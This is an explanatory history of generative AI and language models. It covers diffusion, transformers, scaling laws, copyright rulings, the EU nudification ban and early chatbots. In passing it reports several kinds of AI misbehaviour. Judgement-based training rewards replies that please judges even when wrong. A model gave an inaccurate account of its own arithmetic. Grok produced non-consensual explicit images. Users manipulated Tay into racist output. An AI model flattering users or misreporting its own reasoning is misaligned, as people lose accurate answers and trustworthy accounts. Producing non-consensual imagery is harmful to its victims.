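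Early in training, D detects nearly every fake. When it gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, ln(1 − D) hardly changes if the picture improves slightly, so G learns almost nothing. The researchers therefore trained G to raise ln D instead, which at 1% is about 100 times as sensitive to a small change in D's underlying score. G could also end up making nearly the same picture whatever random numbers it received, a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario".

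Judging the results was also difficult. Goodfellow and colleagues used a statistical estimate of how well the generated samples covered the test data, but said that it worked badly for data as complex as pictures and that they knew of no better method. By the end of the decade, adversarial networks could produce sharp photographs of people who did not exist, but training them remained delicate.

### Learning to remove noise

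Most later image systems use diffusion, which needs only one network and trains it on a task with a known answer. A program adds random noise to a real picture, and the network has to work out what was added. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed that a network trained this way could make high-quality pictures.

They added the noise in 1,000 small steps, but a formula gives the result after any number of them at once:

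xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

Here x₀ is the original picture, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over the steps. For example, a pixel might have brightness 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, at a step where ᾱₜ is 0.25. If the noise for that pixel is −1, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 1, or −0.47. If the network estimates the noise as −0.9, the squared error, which training reduces, is 0.01, and the implied original brightness is 0.63. By the last step, less than 1% of the original brightness is left in the mixture.

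To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and works back through the steps. At each step, the network estimates the noise and the program subtracts a small part of it, then adds a little fresh noise, except at the last step. Removing all the noise at once would produce a blur, because almost any picture could lie behind pure noise, and the guess with the smallest squared error is the average of them all. Each small step narrows the possibilities, and the random noise determines which picture emerges. The same procedure works for other kinds of data. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists uses in protein design and weather forecasting.

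Ho and colleagues compared two versions of the training objective. One came directly from probability theory and measured how well the model fitted the data. The other dropped the weighting the theory prescribed, so that training put less emphasis on pictures with very little noise. The first fitted the data slightly better but produced worse pictures, scoring 13.51 on a standard measure of picture quality where lower is better, compared with 3.17 for the second. Most of the information in the theoretical measure described details too fine for people to see.

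That quality measure, the Fréchet inception distance, is also a proxy. It compares the statistics of a recognition network's responses to real and generated pictures. Researchers usually take the real pictures from the training set, so a program that copied the training set would get a perfect score.

### How a sentence steers the picture

A system that makes pictures from descriptions has to connect words to pixels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models from Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) described OpenAI's CLIP, which learned this connection from 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Training adjusts both networks so that each picture's list is closer to its own caption's than to that of any other caption in the batch. Suppose a photograph of a dog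 scores 3 for closeness to its own caption and 1 and 0 for two others. CLIP converts the scores into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and the training penalty is −ln(0.84), or 0.17. CLIP needs no fixed list of categories, because any sentence can serve as a label.

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) reduced the amount of computation that diffusion requires. Their system compresses a picture, runs diffusion on the compressed version and expands the result. In Stable Diffusion, which grew out of this work, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. CLIP's text network, a transformer (the type of network also used in chatbots), converts the prompt into numbers that the denoising network uses at every step.

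The program then exaggerates the effect of the prompt. It estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without, and extrapolates:

estimate = without + s × (with − without).

If the two estimates for a value are −0.6 with the prompt and −0.5 without, and s is 7.5, the program uses −1.25. A larger s makes pictures match the prompt more closely but makes them more alike.

### From DALL-E to the closure of Sora

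OpenAI's first DALL-E, in January 2021, built a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. DALL-E 2 switched to diffusion in 2022. That August, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's parameters, so anyone with a good graphics card could run it, retrain it or delete the filter that blocked sexual images. By 2024, music systems such as Suno and Udio were making complete songs with vocals from a written description. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving more than 50,000 fully machine-made tracks a day, about a third of all uploads.

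For video, the program removes noise from blocks that span several frames, which helps keep objects consistent over time. OpenAI showed its first Sora model in February 2024. The company wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that simple behaviours such as object permanence, where things continue to exist while hidden, had emerged in the first model from larger-scale training. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which added speech and sound effects that matched the pictures, along with an app for making and sharing videos.

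The Sora app reached the top of Apple's App Store, but OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing the app, which became unavailable on 26 April. OpenAI told CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs, and that the Sora team would work on simulating the world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*, 2026). Citing other reports, Rahul M adds in *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (2026) that OpenAI wanted the chips for more profitable work such as coding and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, but that deal ended too.

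Copyright holders and people worried about fake videos of real people had complained about the app from the start, but none of these reports shows that the complaints led to the closure. Cost is the better-supported explanation. BGR's *OpenAI Is Shutting Down Sora* mentions reports that Sora could be costing more than $15 million a day, though OpenAI has not confirmed that figure.

Machine-made video continued after the closure. Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* describes growing use by film studios, including a claim that Netflix made *El Eternauta* ten times faster with such tools than with conventional effects. In October 2026 OpenAI was in talks to give Sora access to a film-tools start-up co-founded by Bill Peebles, who used to lead research on the model, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). PYMNTS also describes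 Kaon AI, a company that generates video for each viewer instead of recommending existing videos. If that works, a feed would no longer be limited to what other people have made.

### Can people tell?

*AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (Porter and Machery, 2024) compared poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, with the first poems ChatGPT 3.5 produced when asked to imitate each poet's style. In the first experiment, 1,634 participants each judged whether ten poems were written by a person or a machine. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the machine's poems higher overall, but gave a poem lower ratings when told that a machine had written it. Few participants were experts in poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that readers preferred the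 machine's poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence.

People are not much better than chance at telling AI-generated pictures from others. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca and colleagues at Microsoft collected about 287,000 judgements from 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. About 11,000 people took the blogger Scott Alexander's 2024 test of 50 artworks, and their median score was 60%. He had left out AI-generated pictures with obvious faults, so his test shows what a person can get from these systems by choosing carefully, not what they usually produce.

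Deezer and the polling company Ipsos (2025) played three music tracks to 9,000 people in eight countries and reported that 97% could not tell which ones were fully machine-made. The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because 87.5% of listeners guessing at random would fail if they had to classify all three tracks correctly.

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training and several chatbots to imitate 50 award-winning authors. In blind comparisons by 159 readers, the expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the chatbots had only instructions and examples. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author, and the experts came to prefer the machine's versions for both style and quality.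 The excerpts were short, so the study does not show that a machine could sustain a novel. But it does suggest that the flat style many readers associate with chatbots comes partly from how companies train them and is not a fixed limit of the method.

### What "creative" means

Psychologists usually call something creative if it is both new and effective, a test that Runco and Jaeger (2012) call *The Standard Definition of Creativity*. A generated picture can meet this definition, because the definition concerns the product and not how it was made.

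Ted Chiang rejects this approach in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, 2024). He argues that art results from many choices. A writer makes about 10,000 in a 10,000-word story, while someone who types a 100-word prompt makes about 100 and leaves the rest to a program that averages other people's choices or imitates a style. Chiang accepts that a person can make art with such a tool, citing the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 pictures to get 20 for an exhibition. His argument is therefore mainly about effort and intention, and a blind test cannot settle it because the viewer sees only the result.

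Blind tests in which people judge single works also don't show how similar the works are to one another. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model, and had 600 others rate them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, they report that the ideas improved the stories, particularly those of less creative writers, but made them more alike.

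### Testing works instead of labels

Nobody can list every correct picture for "a dog on a beach", so people who test a generator have to decide which outputs are unacceptable, then estimate how often they occur. They also have to consider users who look for wordings that get past the filters. Even if only one picture in 10,000 is unacceptable, a service that makes ten million pictures a day produces 1,000 unacceptable ones daily.

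Unlike a wrong label, which usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, a fabricated nude picture of a real person can do harm as soon as others see it. Greater accuracy doesn't reduce this harm, because a more realistic picture is worse for the victim.

Generated pictures can also expose training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. Different starting noise should give different pictures, so they looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same one. Among the 175 million generated pictures, they found near-exact copies of 94 training images, many of them photographs of identifiable people. As with the Netflix ratings, removing names would not have protected these people. The rate was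 low, even though the researchers had chosen the pictures the model was most likely to have memorised. But their test counted only near-exact copies, and they also recovered pictures from Google's Imagen that had appeared just once in its training data.

### Copyright

Courts disagreed in 2025 about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs because its parameters do not store them. Getty had dropped its main complaint about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. A week later a court in Munich ruled that OpenAI's language models did contain copies of nine German songs, because simple prompts could make them reproduce the lyrics. Carlini's results suggest that each court could be right about the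 works it considered, because the image model had memorised a few of its training pictures but not most of them.

American courts have instead asked whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 a judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of lost sales. He added that in many cases such training would be illegal, because a model could flood the market with competing works. The Chakrabarty study offers some of the evidence he found missing, since readers may have less reason to buy an author's books if an $81 imitation is as good.

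All four rulings came from courts of first instance, so none settles the law. Ownership of the output is somewhat clearer in the United States. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, which excludes a picture whose only listed author is a machine.

### Fabricated intimate images

"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nudes. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that apps for making fake pornography have been downloaded hundreds of millions of times. It also reports that Grok, the chatbot built into X, helped produce millions of sexually explicit images without consent, some of them of minors. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* states that 99% of pornographic deepfakes target women, but does not identify the research behind the figure.

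Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban, an amendment to the EU's AI Act, also covers video and audio. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions. A provider breaks the law by selling a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks the law by selling a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification. A user breaks the law only by using a system to make such material.

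The second condition matters most for general image generators, because their makers can no longer argue that they intended the product for something else. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards may include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They must match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them. The rules exclude cartoonish pictures and accidental results, and allow medical uses. They also take into account how a company releases its system, including as open source, where the provider may have no control over later copies.

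Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small companies the limit is the lower of the two. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. Victims can also sue, and prosecutors can bring charges under other laws.

From the same day, providers of older generative systems must mark their output as artificial in a form that software can read. A mark may help a newspaper that receives a suspicious photograph, but it does little for someone whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of them, since the classmates may already know it is fake. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that removing such images afterwards or being transparent about them was "not nearly enough".

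Enforcement will be harder against companies outside the EU and against people who run a modified model at home. The Commission has started with the routes by which most people find nudification apps, asking Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep the apps off their services (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies to think more about safeguards.

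## One language model for many tasks, 2017–2022

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers found that a program trained only to predict the next piece of a text could also translate, summarise, answer questions and do some arithmetic, with no separate training for any of these tasks. Jelinek's group at IBM had already used word prediction for speech recognition in the 1970s. The new programs used a different kind of network and learned from thousands of times as much text.

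### The penalty for one token

Language models process text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). To build such a vocabulary, a program starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. For example, it might merge "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". Rare words stay in several pieces, so the model can handle any text, including misspellings and invented names.

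The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. When Radford and colleagues asked GPT-2 which country has the panda as its national animal, it gave "China" a probability of 76.8%. If a training text had continued with "China", the penalty would have been −ln(0.768), or 0.26. The penalty for a continuation with a probability of 1% would have been 4.6. This penalty is the log loss used for ad clicks and for AlexNet's photographs, now with 50,257 possible answers. Each next token in the text is the label for the tokens before it, so a page of 1,000 tokens gives 999 training examples.

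This vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens and 127 trillion triples, and most long sentences have never appeared before. The model therefore can't rely on counting what followed each sequence in the past. It has to estimate what comes next from similar texts, and a neural network learns which similarities are useful.

### What attention computes

Before 2017, most networks for language were recurrent. They processed one word at a time and kept a running summary, so training was slow and information from the start of a long sentence could be lost. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network without recurrence in which each word can draw directly on any other.

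*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) shows why this helps with an example. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet", "it" means the road, but changing "wet" to "tired" makes "it" mean the chicken.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, from which it calculates three more lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another's key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, much as matrix factorisation compared a Netflix user with a film. The full calculation is

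attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, dₖ is the length of each key, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the keys have four entries, so that √dₖ is 2, and consider only three of the earlier words. The query for "tired" scores 4 against "chicken", 0 against "road" and 2 against "it". Dividing by 2 gives 2, 0 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 67%, 9% and 24%. The network adds up the three words' values in those proportions, so the new list for "tired" contains mostly information about the chicken. For "wet", a different query could give the most weight to "road". Training sets the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes a rule about pronouns. Dividing by √dₖ keeps scores from growing so large when the keys have many entries that softmax puts nearly all the weight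 on one word and training stalls.

The original transformer stacked six layers, each of which ran eight of these attention calculations in parallel and then processed each token separately with a small network. It also added numbers that encoded each token's position, because attention alone ignores word order. In the part that generated text, a mask hid later tokens so that the network could not copy the one it was supposed to predict. This let the model train on every position in a text at once, which suits graphics cards.

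Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation and trained it on pairs of sentences. It beat the best earlier systems on a standard English–German test, and its largest version took only three and a half days to train on eight graphics cards. Its main drawback is that it compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons.

### Tasks that occur in ordinary text

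OpenAI trained GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, only to predict the next token. Radford and colleagues expected it to learn other tasks as a result, because people demonstrate those tasks in ordinary writing. If a web page gives an English sentence and then its French translation, a model can predict the French words well only by using the English ones. A translation system trained on sentence pairs has the same objective, calculated only on the French words. A model that predicted text perfectly would therefore also translate perfectly wherever a translation came next. It was less certain whether training in practice would come close to this.

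The training text came from about 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. OpenAI kept only links that had received at least three points from other users, as a simple sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. It also tried to remove pages that weren't in English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, often as phrases quoted in English articles.

GPT-2 could do several tasks in a rudimentary way. It translated French into English better than some earlier systems that had learned without example translations, but much worse than the best of them. When researchers added "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after a news article, it wrote something like a summary. The prompt did help, since the score fell by 6.4 points without it, but even the prompted summaries scored barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. On questions about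 a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, although it often took shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the passage.

GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. When asked which state forms the western boundary of Montana, it answered "Montana" and assigned that answer a probability of 52.3%. But the largest of the four versions that OpenAI trained, the full GPT-2, answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest, which suggested that an even larger model would do better.

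### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published the paper but released only the smallest version of the model, with 117 million parameters. The company said it was worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

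Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger for publicity and complained that they could not check its claims without the model. The delay also gave limited protection, because in August two graduate students at Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they said had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

GPT-2 did little visible harm, so the critics were probably right about that model. OpenAI's staged release was still reasonable, because the company had no list of uses to test beforehand and could watch what people did with a weaker version first. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the parameters private and sold access over the internet. This let it cut off users who misused the model, but outside researchers could study the model only on the company's terms.

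### Scaling laws

The case for building larger models became quantitative with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the average penalty per token, L, fell along a smooth curve. If there is plenty of data, then

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that store the vocabulary. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. Similar formulas hold for the amount of data and of computing, while the network's shape matters little. The improvements are reliable but expensive. With computing used as well as possible the exponent is only 0.05, so halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing.

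Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra computing power to make models larger. For a tenfold increase in computing, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released a few months later, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2, and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

This advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

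L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, since nobody can fully predict what people will write. The other two terms are the costs of having too few parameters and too little text. Computing is roughly proportional to N × D, and the best way to spend it was to increase both equally, so ten times the budget should buy about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text.

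DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which was trained with about the same amount of computing as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and took less computing to run.

The earlier error came partly from the training schedule. Developers normally shrink the steps by which they adjust a model's parameters as training goes on, which lowers the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, so they took their figures for shorter training from partway through longer runs, when the steps were still large. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that this made training on less text look worse than it was. Kaplan and colleagues therefore overestimated how much text small computing budgets needed,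 which made the need for text seem to grow more slowly with the budget than it does.

Their estimates also had flaws. One of their three methods gave an optimal size of only 40 billion parameters for the compute used to train Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate that method and found its margins of error implausibly narrow. The corrected estimate still supported growing model size and training data at roughly the same rate.

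Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 on fewer than two. The 20-to-1 ratio became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it minimises only the loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may train a small model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run. The formulas also summarise experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating them as universal theorems, since the slope can differ from one range to another.

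### Learning from examples in the prompt

To adapt a language model to a task, researchers had usually trained it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put a few examples in GPT-3's prompt instead and left its parameters alone. A prompt of this kind looks like this:

> The kettle boiled, so Ana made a pot of ____. → tea
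>
> Tom left his umbrella at home and got soaked by the ____. → rain
>
> The library had closed, so Mia could not return her ____. →

The model continues the text, and the most likely continuation is one word that fits the gap. Brown and colleagues used this format for LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. The examples in the prompt make it clear that the answer must end the sentence. Without them, the model may give the beginning of a longer phrase.

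The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tests. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual knowledge, and HellaSwag tests the ability to choose the most sensible ending to a story or a set of instructions.

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
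| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |

GPT-3 beat the best earlier systems on the first two tests. On the other two, it fell well short of systems trained further for the task. People score 95.6% on HellaSwag. GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none, perhaps because it needs several to recognise the pattern.

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it met in training. They had also tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Their later checks found that this had little effect on most test results.

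### From application to general-purpose technology

In 2021 more than 100 researchers at Stanford named such systems "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues). Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks. This reuse also creates a risk, because a fault in the model can pass into every product built on it. If a hospital, a bank and a school each adapt the same model, their systems may all make the same mistake, whereas three separately trained models would probably fail in different ways.

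DeepMind's Gato (2022) extended the approach beyond language with a single transformer of about 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted text, pictures, button presses and arm movements into tokens and trained the model to predict the text and actions, using the pictures only as input. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. AlphaZero, by contrast, had needed a separate network for each game. But Gato learned most of its game and control tasks by imitating programs that had each been trained on a single task. It therefore showed that one network can hold many skills, but gave much less evidence about whether such a network can acquire new ones.

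Dhar argues that pretrained models turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology, like electricity. He divides the history of AI into four paradigms: expert systems took their knowledge from people, machine learning added databases, deep learning added raw pictures and sound, and general intelligence added nearly everything people have put online. In his example, a hospital that trained a model on its own cases to predict pneumonia could not assume that the model would work at another hospital. A pretrained model, by contrast, can combine knowledge about pneumonia with knowledge about other diseases and places.

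Dhar is right about how people use the models, because one model now does work that once needed many, and lawmakers have since had to define "general-purpose" models. His table also lists "understands the world" as an ability of the newest paradigm, but that claim remains in dispute. *From So Simple a Beginning* (Shadbolt, 2022) discussed GPT-3 and still concluded that AI systems were narrow and that general intelligence was unlikely any time soon.

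### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion in which participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's new abilities came just from more parameters and more text. Scaling laws had predicted GPT-3's loss quite well, but not what it would be able to do.

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) saw a safety problem in how unpredictably specific abilities can appear as models grow. On three-digit addition, one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter version 8% of the time, and the full model 80% of the time. Nobody who had seen only the smaller models would have expected that jump. A developer can therefore forecast fairly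 accurately how well its next model will predict text without knowing whether it will help someone write malicious software.

Such changes barely affect the average loss because each ability involves so few tokens. Suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum. If a larger model reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.5, the chance of a right answer rises from 0.7% to 61%, but the average loss falls by only 0.0000045, which is too little to notice.

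Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer has five tokens and the model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the reported jumps appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers.

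This explains many of the jumps, but it removes less of the safety problem than the title suggests. A sum or a computer program with one wrong token is usually useless, so the all-or-nothing score is often what matters in practice. Forecasters could do better by tracking the smoother measure if they know which ability to track before it appears, but with a general-purpose model, people often don't learn that an ability exists until a user finds it.

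### Is it still only association?

The pretraining objective is statistical, because it rewards a network only for giving high probability to the token that came next. The dispute is about what the network has to learn to do this well.

Judea Pearl complained that such systems are "just fitting a curve to data". He wanted programs to reason through relationships that human experts had defined, so that they could show how they reached a conclusion, as Thomas Haigh explains in Communications of the ACM. The weights in a neural network have no documented connection to particular pieces of knowledge. Pearl also holds that association alone cannot reveal causes. For example, a shop's receipts could not show what would happen if it moved the beer. Language models complicate this objection because their training text includes reports by people who made such changes and saw the results. A model can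 repeat those causal conclusions, but that is different from working out a new one.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known version of the sceptical view in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They describe a language model as stitching together word sequences from its training data based on how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". In this view, readers supply the meaning, as ELIZA's users did.

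Haigh tested this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching does not help, and he reports in Communications of the ACM that ChatGPT recommended switching in every one. In one version, the host opened the door with the car behind it, and ChatGPT still advised switching to the remaining closed door. In another, the contestant wanted a goat, but ChatGPT explained how to win the car.

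These answers are good evidence that the model was relying on the familiar puzzle. But people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. Haigh's test also covers only one chatbot, from about 2024.

A larger study from the same year, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and gave 185. Accuracy fell by 65% for the worst-affected model, but by only about 17% for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

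Any single failure of this kind may be temporary. In July 2023 Dhar reported that ChatGPT could not work out what "it" meant in a sentence about a trophy that wouldn't fit into a suitcase because "it was too small". In the later magazine version of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that newer versions answered correctly. That doesn't prove they had gained common sense, because the puzzle is famous and its answer appears in many texts. Haigh's puzzles will have the same problem now that he has published them, so a fair test needs new alterations each time.

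Some researchers study the inside of a network instead of judging its answers. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists contained only the names of squares. The researchers gave the model no rules or picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained a second network to read the state of each square from the first one's internal numbers, and it was wrong only about 2% of the time. When they altered those numbers as if a disc had changed colour, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is strong evidence that the model uses an internal record of the board and not just a store of common move sequences.

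However, such a record may be unreliable. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed turns that were possible, even though the street map implied by their predictions contained roads that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers identified internal steps in a commercial chatbot model. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a pattern for Texas and then one for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas pattern with California's, the model answered "Sacramento". When it wrote rhyming couplets, it often chose the rhyme before starting the line. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the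 model said it had carried the one, but it had actually used one path to estimate the rough total and another to work out the last digit. These methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

Mathematics can also test for more than recall, because examiners can set unpublished problems. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of six new problems, enough for a gold medal. The contest's own graders marked Google's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its answers, so Google's result is better verified. Independent marking matters because a wrong proof can read as smoothly as a right one. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step, so they didn't need a marker. These results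 are hard to explain as combining memorised solutions. But all three systems had further training in solving problems, so the results show what such networks can learn, but much less about what they learn from predicting text alone.

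## Systems that hold conversations, 2015–2025

A language model trained only to predict text does not reliably answer questions. GPT-3 might follow one question with five more, because lists of questions are common on the web. Researchers turned such models into chatbots by training them first on records of conversations, and later on people's judgements of their replies. Training on judgements made chatbots far more useful, but it also rewards replies that please the people judging them, even if those replies are wrong.

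### Learning conversation from transcripts

Most chatbots in 2015 still relied on rules or stored phrases, as ELIZA had. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, instead used a recurrent network that took in what one person had said and predicted the reply, one word at a time. They trained one version on chats from an IT helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Subtitles do not show who is speaking, so the researchers treated every sentence as a reply to the one before it.

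Four people compared the subtitle version with CleverBot, a popular older chatbot, on 200 questions. At least three of the four preferred the new model's answer on 97 questions and CleverBot's on 60. The rest were ties or disagreements. But the new model answered that it was a lawyer when asked what its job was, and a doctor when asked what it did. Film characters have many jobs, and nothing in the training required two answers to come from the same character. Vinyals and Le wrote that they had optimised "the wrong objective function", because people converse to exchange information over many turns, while the model learned only to produce a likely next sentence.

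In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the manner of a young American woman. Microsoft said it had built Tay from public data and from material by its staff, including improvisational comedians. Tay also used people's replies to refine its model, according to Harvard D3's *TayTweets with Trolls* (2017). Within hours it was repeating racist and sexist remarks and then producing its own, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to. Microsoft published no technical account, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Tay's other offensive output it had learned from users.

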